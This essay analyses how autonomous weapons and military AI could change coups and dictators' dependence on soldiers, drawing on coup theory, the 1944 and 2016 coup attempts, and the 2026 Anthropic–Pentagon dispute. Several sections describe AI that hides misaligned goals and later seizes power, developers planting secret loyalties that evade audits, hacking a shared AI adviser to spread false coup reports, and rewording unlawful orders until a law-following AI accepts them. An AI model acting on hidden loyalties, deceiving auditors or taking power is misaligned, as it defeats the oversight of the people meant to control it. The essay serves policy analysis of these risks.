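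An assault with no soldiers on the battlefield still depends on people, because human operators steer most ground robots from a distance and any of them can refuse. Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades, but mainly for narrow tasks. Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and dives into them, and the American Phalanx gun can automatically shoot at missiles approaching a ship. Many newer attack drones can keep following a target after losing contact with the pilot who selected it.

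The step from remote control to autonomy could be quick where the hardware already exists. Horowitz points out that an autonomous version of the American Reaper drone would look the same from the outside, because only the software would differ. But the software would find it harder to identify targets in a city than at sea, because a protest leader looks much like anyone else in the crowd, while a radar gives off a recognizable signal.

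As of late 2026, machines are closer to replacing the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd than to replacing the police who keep order afterwards. A ruler who doesn't care who dies could clear a square with existing armed drones. But governing a city requires people to search flats, question suspects and make arrests, and robots can do little of this.

### The people behind the machines

Roff accepts the objection that leaders will always need large bureaucracies, whose members will want something in return, but replies that every earlier system of terror also relied on people to inflict the violence, and that rulers had to keep those people content. Automated violence would remove this weakness. Roff is less sure that it would keep a ruler in power for long. That might depend on the type of regime, its technology, and whether it had foreign aid or natural resources to live on.

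A reader commenting on Roff's post makes a more modest case, in which riot-control robots still need human operators. A regime would need fewer operators than riot police, could check digital records of everything they did, and could house them in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could watch many unarmed staff. The robots could also take more risks than police officers and use less lethal force, so they would be less likely to create martyrs. This version is more convincing for the near future because it doesn't require autonomous machines.

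But each remaining person would matter more. If ten of the 400 soldiers guarding a ministry refuse an order, 390 are left, but if ten operators control 400 robots there and all ten refuse, the ministry has no guard. Ten people in one room can also agree to refuse more easily than 400 soldiers spread around a building, though the loyalists watching them would try to prevent it.

Robots also need mechanics, programmers, and people to fuel and arm them. Horowitz expects that armies using AI to manage battles will have to recruit, train and promote people who understand both military operations and the software. These specialists could become a new group of officers for a distrustful ruler to fear. They would be hard to replace, and the ruler might not understand their work well enough to check it. Threatening them would be risky, since a frightened mechanic can make a bad repair that nobody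 notices until the machine is used in combat. Foreign suppliers have leverage too, as Russian units discovered when they lost Starlink in February 2026.

Davidson answers that more advanced AI could replace these people as well. In the AXRP interview, he describes a military regime in Ghana that gave up power because much of society was so dissatisfied that it stopped cooperating. A regime with sufficiently powerful AI might not need that cooperation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that new rulers could even replace their closest allies with AI, and that strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

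These possibilities depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts and on robots that can do any manual job, both far beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since, but a ruler would also need factories, power stations and repair shops that ran without people. Until those exist, automation can change which workers a ruler depends on and reduce their number, but the ruler will still need some.

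### Faults, misalignment and obedience

Machines might also fail to obey. Robots that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers usually make mistakes one at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 percent chance of a fault. If the faults are independent, about ten robots will fail and the rest can carry on. If the fault is in their shared software, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but the shared fault could leave the ruler with no working robots in the middle of an uprising.

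A more serious danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Davidson and colleagues think that people would probably not stage a coup with obviously misaligned systems, but might do so with systems that hid their real goals. Such a coup could succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves. A ruler who had dismissed the human soldiers would have nobody left to stop the AI systems.

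Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower way for a ruler to lose control. Politicians could come to rely on AI for advice on what to do, how to write the laws and even what the law is. They would still hold office, but they would no longer really make the important decisions. A dictator who automated the government to escape dependence on officials could end up in the same position.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the strictest authoritarian governments can't hold autonomous AI to account, partly because punishment has no effect on it. In Feaver's theory, a principal has two tools, monitoring and punishment, and a ruler can use only the first on a machine. The ruler has to rely on engineers to design and test it well. Veitch's argument is mainly about legal responsibility, though. A ruler may not care whether a weapon is legally responsible as long as it works,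 and reliable engineering would meet most of the ruler's needs.

Even a machine that worked perfectly might obey the wrong person. A machine that obeys whoever holds the office of president will also obey a usurper who seizes it, just as a coded weapon lock opens for anyone who has the code. If engineers program the machine to obey one named individual instead, nobody may be able to control it after that individual dies, including the chosen heir. Engineers could also program machines to refuse unlawful orders, as some proposed safeguards would require, but a ruler who bought them to avoid refusals would have little interest in that.

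Loyal people can also judge whether the ruler really means an order. An officer who knows the ruler well might realize that an order came from an impostor, or that plotters were forcing the ruler to give it. A machine that checked only a code and a voice would carry the order out. Engineers could build the machine to judge the ruler's intent, but it might then refuse a genuine order by mistake.

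## Central command systems as targets for plotters

If one command system directs most of an army's weapons, whoever captures that system controls the army. Centralized command might therefore only move the danger of a coup from the barracks to the headquarters. In South Korea, for example, the head of the merged security command used it to take power.

The danger depends on how much plotters gain by capturing a headquarters. In past coups they often gained less than they hoped, because the people who received their orders could still decide whether to believe them.

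### Why plotters seize communications

Luttwak explains that plotters want a monopoly on information during the few hours when most of the armed forces have not yet taken sides. They hold the broadcaster people most associate with the government and silence the others. They also cut the government's links to its troops. If loyal units reach the capital only after most officials have accepted the new government, they will be an isolated band of rebels.

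In July 1918 the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a rival party, tried to overthrow the Bolsheviks in Moscow. They arrested the head of the secret police, took the telegraph office, and used it to send appeals across Russia for support. But they did not take the telephone office, and Lenin used the telephone to call in the troops that crushed them.

In the preface to the 2016 edition, Luttwak writes that plotters can no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen stations and social media matter more. Yet in the revised chapter on planning, he still calls control of the mass media the plotters' most important weapon for establishing their authority. Both statements could be true if a monopoly on information is as valuable as ever but much harder to get.

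### Coups as contests over expectations

Naunihal Singh's theory, which helped explain the soldiers' hesitation in Moscow in 1991, also explains why communications matter so much. His book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Officers who dislike a ruler may obey because they expect everyone else to obey. If they come to expect everyone to follow the plotters, they will follow them too.

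Suppose a battalion commander values ending up on the winning side at 100 and on the losing side at 0. He prefers the present ruler, so staying loyal is worth an extra 20 to him whoever wins. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, joining is worth 100*p* and staying loyal is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 20, so he will join if *p* is above 60 percent. The plotters can therefore get him to join by convincing him that they are winning, even if he still prefers the ruler.

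According to Australian Outlook, Singh uses the phrase "making a fact" for bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined a coup. In the AXRP interview, Tom Davidson says plotters commonly call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Each commander who stays silent makes the claim more believable to the others.

Singh's evidence includes 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, along with 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* reports that almost 70 percent of the attempts led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40 percent of those led by majors and colonels and under 30 percent of those led from the lower ranks. Generals can summon other commanders and claim to speak for the army, as the theory requires. But they also command more troops, which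 could be a simpler explanation for their higher success rate.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises other doubts. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages that officers received, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. The reviewer also suggests that a convincing message may depend on the regime already being unpopular. In that case, expectations would partly reflect how much support each side already had.

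### Berlin, 20 July 1944

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944 had few troops of their own. They planned to use the Reserve Army, the troops inside Germany under General Fromm, by sending it orders it had already prepared to carry out. General Friedrich Olbricht's office had drawn up a plan called Valkyrie to mobilize reinforcements quickly, and he later extended it to cover unrest at home. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes how the commanders of Germany's military districts reported to Olbricht's staff every Friday on the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units, so the plotters always knew which troops they could call on.

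The conspirators wrote their orders in advance, to be sent by teleprinter. In the first message, they announced that Hitler was dead and accused party leaders of exploiting the situation to seize power. They also put the police, the Waffen-SS and all Nazi Party officials under the army, according to *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, as translated in German History in Documents and Images. In a second message, they ordered troops to occupy telephone exchanges and transmitters and to arrest senior party and SS leaders. A district commander who believed these messages would have thought he was stopping a coup by obeying them.

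Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb went off at Hitler's East Prussian headquarters at 12:42 p.m. but did not kill Hitler. The plan also required General Erich Fellgiebel to cut the headquarters' radio, telephone and teleprinter links, according to Taylor, writing for the Warfare History Network, but the links did not stay cut. Olbricht started Valkyrie only at about 4 p.m., and the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* reports that most districts received his orders late, along with contrary orders from Hitler's headquarters.

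Some officers obeyed the plotters. In Paris, troops put the SS and the Gestapo out of action for several hours, and commanders in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out part of the plan. In Berlin, Major Otto Remer had orders to arrest Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, but Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, and Remer turned against the coup. The radio announced that Hitler had survived, but at 9:05 p.m. Stauffenberg was still telling the districts that Hitler was dead. Fromm had Stauffenberg and three others shot that night.

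Jander thinks the plotters relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". The orders did work for a time in several cities, which suggests that control of a headquarters is most useful before officers can check its orders. Hitler's survival changed officers' expectations, but it also kept soldiers bound by the personal oath they had sworn to him. The failure therefore fits Singh's theory but doesn't prove that fear of joining the losing side mattered most.

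### Istanbul and Ankara, 15 July 2016

The Turkish plotters of 2016 could reach one another instantly. At 21:15 a major in Istanbul opened a WhatsApp group, and @trbrtc and @hasavrat (2016) translated its messages in *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group*. At 21:29 the major asked for help because one officer could not convince his own unit, though another plotter soon reported that the unit was on board. By 22:06 most of the Istanbul police chief's deputies had reportedly agreed to obey. Several plotters wrote that they were ignoring repeated calls from their superiors.

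The plotters also needed technical help. At 21:56 they reported that they had seized a control centre called AKOM but could not cut its video feeds, and they asked for air force technicians. The feeds stopped about half an hour later.

The plotters in Turkey's failed coup repeatedly asked one another whether anyone had captured the commander of the First Army, who was still free. In Ankara they captured the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar. He refused to join them, and rival groups of officers fought inside his headquarters, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*. The plotters held Akar and part of his headquarters but could not use his authority to bring over the rest of the army.

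Soldiers took the state broadcaster, TRT, but private stations stayed on the air. Around midnight, a plotter warned the group that someone had to silence those stations, according to Techdirt's *This Is What It Was Like To Take Part*. Soon afterwards, President Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call on CNN Türk, a private station. Officers who were waiting to see which side would win now knew that he was alive and free. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) argue in *Turkey* that the ruling party's hold on conventional and social media helped it bring supporters into the streets.

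The crowds may have influenced officers too. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a model in which protests against a leader help elites coordinate a coup, because everyone sees the protests and knows that others see them too. Crowds that oppose a coup could have the reverse effect, by showing each undecided officer that the others have reason to doubt the plotters.

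The Strategy Bridge cites Turkey's failed coup as evidence against Singh's argument, because the plotters took over both TRT and CNN Türk. But they reached CNN Türk only after it had broadcast Erdoğan's call. Singh also argues that the content of the message matters. RUSI, the British defence research institute, similarly attributes the failure to the lack of an effective political and communications plan.

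Other explanations rely less on expectations. SETA's *July 15 Revisited*, from a research institute close to the Turkish government, says the plotters brought the start forward from 3 a.m. to 8 p.m. because they feared exposure, which confused their chain of command. DW's *Coup failure* argues that the outcome might have been quite different if the helicopter team sent to capture Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. These accounts are hard to separate from Singh's, because a captured president could not have made the call.

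### A headquarters without troops

In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, many people speculated that Iraqi officers might overthrow Saddam Hussein. White (2003) argued in *The Complexities of a Military Coup against Saddam*, a Washington Institute analysis, that a "staff coup" by headquarters personnel would probably fail. Staff officers could plan and launch it but could not sustain it against organized troops loyal to the regime. They would need combat units close to Baghdad, which in practice meant the Republican Guard. Anything smaller than a division would probably be too weak, and the regular army was too far away.

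Recruiting those units would also make the plot more likely to leak. Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away. With 40 members, the chance that the regime finds out is 87 percent. Limiting the plot to four staff officers would lower that chance to 19 percent, but they would be too few to fight the Republican Guard.

No staff coup took place in Baghdad, so White's forecast remains untested. The Berlin plotters of 1944 were in a position much like the one White describes, since they had a headquarters and a teleprinter network but depended on other officers for troops.

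### When the orders go to machines

AI could help such plotters even if people still did all the fighting. Forethought describes a scenario in which most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be a far more efficient way to "make a fact" than a meeting of commanders, but it would work only if officers trusted the system more than a colleague on the telephone.

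Autonomous weapons would change coups more, by making them depend less on what officers expect and more on who holds the right credentials. The battalion commander in the earlier example joins a coup only if he thinks it has a better than 60 percent chance. A machine that checks only whether an order carries the right digital signature would carry out a signed order whatever the coup's chances.

If Olbricht had sent his orders to machines of this kind, they could have occupied the government quarter while human commanders were still trying to find out whether Hitler was dead. To stop the machines, Hitler would have needed a code that overrode the plotters' codes and a way to transmit it; his voice on the telephone would not have been enough. White's objection would also be much weaker, because four people in a headquarters could control combat units without recruiting any commanders.

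Credentials can also protect a ruler. If he keeps a master key that cancels all others, he might stop a coup in seconds, whereas Hitler's side took most of a day to defeat one. Plotters would have to take that key or prevent him from using it. Automated forces would therefore make a coup harder for a colonel in a distant barracks but easier for someone inside the control room.

Even plotters who controlled every drone would need officials to collect taxes and bank staff to make payments. Those people, and any human units left in the army, would decide whether to cooperate based partly on who they thought had won. That might be harder to prove than it was during the failed coups in Germany in 1944 and Turkey in 2016, because AI can now imitate a ruler's face and voice. Officers might believe a forged call from the ruler or dismiss a real one.

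### Who could gain control

Three groups might capture a central command system:

| Group | Main advantage | Main difficulty | What the ruler can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | They already have valid credentials | The ruler knows who they are and can watch them | Require several people to approve major orders |
| Developers | They can alter the system before the army receives it | They may have no forces of their own and no place in the government | Inspect the software and its training data |
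| Outside intruders | They can act from a distance and hide who they are | They must find a weakness and have someone ready to govern | Isolate the network and repair weaknesses |

Staff with access to the command system are the most immediate danger because they need no new technology to misuse it. The July 1944 plotters in Berlin used a communications network that some of them ran as part of their jobs. Requiring several people to approve each order would help, but the ruler would have to either accept the same limit on his own orders or keep a way around it, which plotters could try to use.

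The developers of a central command system could make it secretly loyal to another party, such as a company executive, an official or a foreign government. The system would then follow the ruler's orders and pass his tests until that party told it to act.

Forethought describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, until some of the systems design or run military equipment. Tests at the time of purchase might come too late, because the AI systems doing the development would already be working to defeat the tests. This scenario requires AI that can do most AI research with little human supervision. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system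 without anyone noticing.

In a small experiment described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models did not detect the loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured, and usually missed it even then. Checking the training data was more effective. The models were much smaller than the most advanced ones and had no connection to weapons, so the result is weak evidence of how a military system would behave. But it suggests that a ruler who buys software abroad without seeing its training data has little chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

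AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that this could let people inside a company accumulate power undetected. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said he knew of no case of arms manufacturers staging a coup with their own weapons. Manufacturers needed soldiers to use the weapons, and several rival companies would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI supplier would not have to conspire with rivals.

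A dictator has some protection against developers in his own country, because his police can watch and arrest them. He has less against a foreign supplier, which might want to influence or disable his army without governing his country.

**Intruders.** An intruder might be able to hack enough weapons for a coup because, as Forethought points out, systems from one developer may share the same weaknesses. Finding a few of these could let the intruder disable some forces and take control of others. A foreign intruder would still need people inside the country to form a government, so it might do more damage by paralysing the ruler's forces while local plotters acted.

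### One system or several

A ruler could protect himself with a new form of counterbalancing, giving rival forces separate command systems, each with its own staff, supplier and keys. To protect democracies from coups, Forethought similarly recommends that several independent providers supply military AI and that nobody control enough of it to seize power. A dictator would want to divide control among his subordinates in this way without accepting a limit on his own.

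In an invented example, plotters have a 10 percent chance of capturing any given system and need most of the army to win. The army uses either one system or three, each of which controls a third of its forces:

| | One system | Three independent systems | Three systems, half of the risk from shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters capture most of the army | 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Plotters capture at least part of it | 10% | 27% | 19% |

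Separate systems make a complete takeover much less likely, but they make it more likely that plotters will gain control of some forces and start a fight. There is similar evidence that human counterweights help defeat coups but can turn a failed coup into a civil war. Much of the protection disappears if the three systems share code, so three products built on the same AI model would be a poor safeguard.

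The ruler would also give up much of what made central AI attractive. Three systems that exchange no data can't combine their sensors into one picture or decide which force should attack which target. They might mistake one another's drones for the enemy's. Luttwak considers the enforced lack of communication between forces a major cause of Arab military defeats. If the ruler alone could connect the systems, he would again have to process more information than one person can handle.

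The rival systems could share a picture of the battlefield but keep separate authority to fire. This would preserve most of the benefit of data fusion, but the shared picture would become a target. A plotter who falsified it could make the presidential guard appear to be attacking the army, and each side might fire believing it was defending itself.

A ruler who trusts his staff and faces a strong foreign army has good reason to keep a single command system, while one who mainly fears a coup has good reason to split it, even though he will then get less military benefit from AI. This weakens the substitution thesis, because the rulers with the strongest motive to replace their officers' judgement with AI also have the strongest motive to split the AI system.

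Such a ruler might use one system for the field army and another, with its own engineers, for the guard in the capital. Plotters who captured the army's system would still have to defeat the guard. But the guardianship dilemma would then apply to the guard's engineers as well as its commanders.

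## Rules on who may command automated forces

A dictator may split his command systems to protect himself from his subordinates. In a democracy, the elected leader may be the one who tries to seize power, so rules on automated forces have to bind the leader as well as subordinates.

### Officers as a check on elected leaders

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made the vote possible.

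American soldiers have a legal duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who gets around this duty while losing an election. The president uses an AI adviser to send a secret order to a team of military hacking agents. The agents take over the opposing candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board.

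Human hackers would have had to refuse the order, and could have gone to prison for murder if they obeyed. The president might escape prosecution under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, which the dissenting justices read as giving presidents immunity for such orders, although other lawyers dispute this. If the dissenters are right, subordinates' fear of punishment is an even more important check on the president, and replacing them with software would remove it.

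A leader can also weaken the check by removing or replacing officers. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army and air force, saying he did not want roadblocks to the president's orders. In September 2026 Hegseth said that the Pentagon had removed about one in five generals and admirals by firing them or cutting their posts. He said that generals who had clung to "the woke department" no longer worked there, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"*.

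In October Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the military's most senior planner. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) reports that the reason was unclear, although an anonymous source cited a lack of confidence in him. Critics worry that Hegseth is removing the armed forces' most capable commanders. Officers who see colleagues dismissed may become less willing to object. However, choosing senior officers is a normal part of civilian control, and a dismissal does not by itself show that an officer had resisted an unlawful order.

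### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use only AI agents that obey their superiors but refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Language models can now read laws directly, so programmers don't have to translate each one into computer code, as many legal scholars once assumed they would. Future agents could also look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

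Under the proposal, an agent would have to pass a test of how reliably it follows the law before a government could give it a sensitive job. Law-following agents could also refuse to deal with agents that could not prove they had passed. This would make it harder for a leader to insert an obedient system into a chain of command. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer testing in advance to lawsuits afterwards because legal immunities often protect governments and officials.

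This would mainly prevent the abuse of singular loyalty. Its main drawback is that the system would sometimes refuse lawful orders. If it wrongly refused 1 percent of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, human lawyers would have to review about ten, which seems manageable. Wrongly refusing to shoot down an incoming missile would be much more serious, because there would be no time for a review.

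A leader could also keep rewording an unlawful order until the system accepted it. If the system recognized 90 percent of unlawful orders and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give the leader a 65 percent chance of getting the order through. The leader could also divide the crime into tasks that look innocent, such as looking up a candidate's travel plans. A permissive action link locks up after too many wrong codes, and designers could similarly have repeated refusals alert someone outside the chain of command.

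The proposal also requires someone to decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should reason about uncertain legal duties, and they expect that even law-following agents will occasionally have to break the law. Legislators would also have to place duties directly on software. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving AI legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

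### Dividing command and suppliers

Forethought's rule is that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to apply it would be to give different officials control of different forces, with keys that work only on their own systems. It is hard to say how many systems would be enough for a coup. Tom Davidson suggests that a loyal tenth of the forces could succeed if the rest stood aside. If he is right, a limit of one tenth per person would be too high unless the other forces were ready to intervene.

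The limit would be especially hard to apply to an American president, whom the Constitution makes commander-in-chief of all the armed forces. Requiring a second official to approve certain orders might be easier, because the president would still command every force but could not give those orders alone.

The rule does not have to make the force less reliable. In the earlier example of nuclear codes, having any two of three headquarters release the codes, rather than a single one, would cut the chance that the weapons could not fire from 30 to about 22 percent and the chance of misuse from 1 to about 0.03 percent. Coded authorization could enforce the same rule for drones.

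These figures assume the three approvers act independently. A president who can dismiss the defence secretary could replace a reluctant one with someone who would approve the order. At least one approver would therefore have to be someone the president can't remove, such as a judge or a leader of the legislature. In the United States, a president would probably challenge this as a violation of the commander-in-chief's powers.

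Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would make it harder for one company to take control of an army through a secret loyalty built into its systems, but getting the separate systems to work together would be difficult. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to bypass one that refuses, much as China's leaders did without General Xu Qinxian in 1989.

### Audits and legislative oversight

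Forethought recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that trained it. The earlier experiment with hidden political loyalties supports examining the data. These audits would require a company to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets, which a spy among the auditors could steal. They would also do little against a system designed to obey the president openly, unless the auditors had the power to reject it.

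Legislators could look for singular loyalty by asking which instructions take priority in a military system and who can change them. Forethought recommends that legislatures hire enough technical staff to understand the answers. It also wants AI companies to tell outsiders what their models can do, how the models are supposed to behave, and how the companies use their computing power. This oversight takes time and risks leaks, and it will be weak if the leader's party controls the legislature and doesn't want the answers.

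A duty to inform legislators can also become a formality. American law requires a defence secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available before excluding a supplier as a security risk, and to tell congressional committees the reasons for the exclusion. When Hegseth excluded the AI company Anthropic in March 2026, his letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered.

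### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing all lawful uses, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

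According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers.

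Hegseth replied that the military needed full access for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, not technology executives, should decide what the armed forces do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

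On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

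Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin pointed out that Michael had written to Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

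The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were enough to show a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

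On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

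### Should a company hold a veto?

The courts were deciding whether the government could exclude Anthropic, not whether a company should limit what an army does. Lin made clear that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline military business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a company that could approve or block operations might use that power for its own ends.

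A better argument for letting companies limit the use of their models is that the people who build a model know how it fails. A company's refusal to supply a model for a particular use is also a little like a soldier's refusal, because it adds one more group whose cooperation the leader needs. A clause allowing any lawful use gives no protection against new uses of the technology that the law does not yet cover. Law-following AI has the same weakness, because it would carry out mass surveillance that no law forbids.

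The word "veto" exaggerates what Anthropic's terms could do. They were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the limits technically. A president staging a coup could have ignored the terms. Anthropic could have gone to court, but a coup may be over in a day, and judges took more than two weeks to grant Anthropic temporary protection after it sued in March.

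It makes sense to let companies set conditions before they sell a model, and to let the government buy from another supplier if it dislikes those conditions. Requiring the military to call a company during an operation is much harder to defend. Limits that matter for democracy should not depend on one company's principles, which its owners or a large contract could change. A legislature has a better claim to set these limits and could apply them to every supplier.

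Without such legislation, the Washington ruling could make law-following AI harder to introduce. If a company trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, and the Pentagon's lawyers considered one of those orders lawful, the company would be doing much the same thing that Katsas said the Pentagon could reasonably fear.

### What is binding now and what is proposed

Some of these safeguards build on American rules that already exist:

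| Safeguard | Existing law, policy or contract | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unlawful orders | Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse | AI agents have a similar duty and pass a test before use |
| Limits on what AI may do | Suppliers' contracts; the Pentagon wants them to allow any lawful use | Limits that the software itself enforces |
| Divided command | Coded locks on nuclear weapons, under presidential control | No one person can direct enough AI systems for a coup; a second authority approves some orders |
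| Several suppliers | The Pentagon may choose among suppliers and exclude one as a security risk | The government must buy critical systems from several |
| Audits | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before military use | Auditors also search the training data and code for hidden loyalties |
| Legislative oversight | Congress receives notice when the Pentagon excludes a risky supplier | Legislators have technical staff and regular information about advanced AI |

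The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This requirement helps prevent accidents, but a president acting alone could satisfy it.

### Speed, repeal and autocrats

A law could require a second approval only for operations inside the country and for changes to who can command the machines. Requiring two approvals for every shot could lose battles, but the orders most useful for a coup are rarely the most urgent ones in a foreign war. A 15-minute wait for approval would be far too long for a gun defending a ship against missiles, but it would matter little when a commander wants to send armed robots into the capital.

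The law would still need an exception for a sudden invasion, and a leader could falsely claim that one was under way. The law could make an emergency order expire after two hours unless the second authority confirmed it. But two hours might be enough to arrest the legislature, so the exception could also be limited to forces near the border.

O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that foreign rivals may adopt AI agents without such constraints and put pressure on democracies to keep up. This is one reason they prefer law-following agents to a ban on government AI, which would give up far more of the benefits.

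A determined leader could also repeal many of the rules. Forethought accepts this but argues that no one person could remove some of them, such as legislative oversight and limits built into the software. Rules may also keep leaders from considering a coup by denying them an easy opportunity. An open attempt to repeal the rules would warn everyone else, which is most useful while human soldiers can still refuse to help.

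Limits built into software will last only if the law requires them of every supplier. Otherwise, a leader does not have to repeal a limit if another supplier will sell a system without it. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, several agencies began cutting off Claude on the same day as Trump's order. Lin later ruled the order unlawful, but the government remained free to end its contracts by lawful means.

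Autocrats have little reason to accept rules that bind them. They might use audits and several suppliers to protect themselves, but law-following AI would not restrain a ruler who can change the law by decree. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies and argues that they matter most in the country with the most advanced AI, because whoever seized power there might eventually control other countries too.
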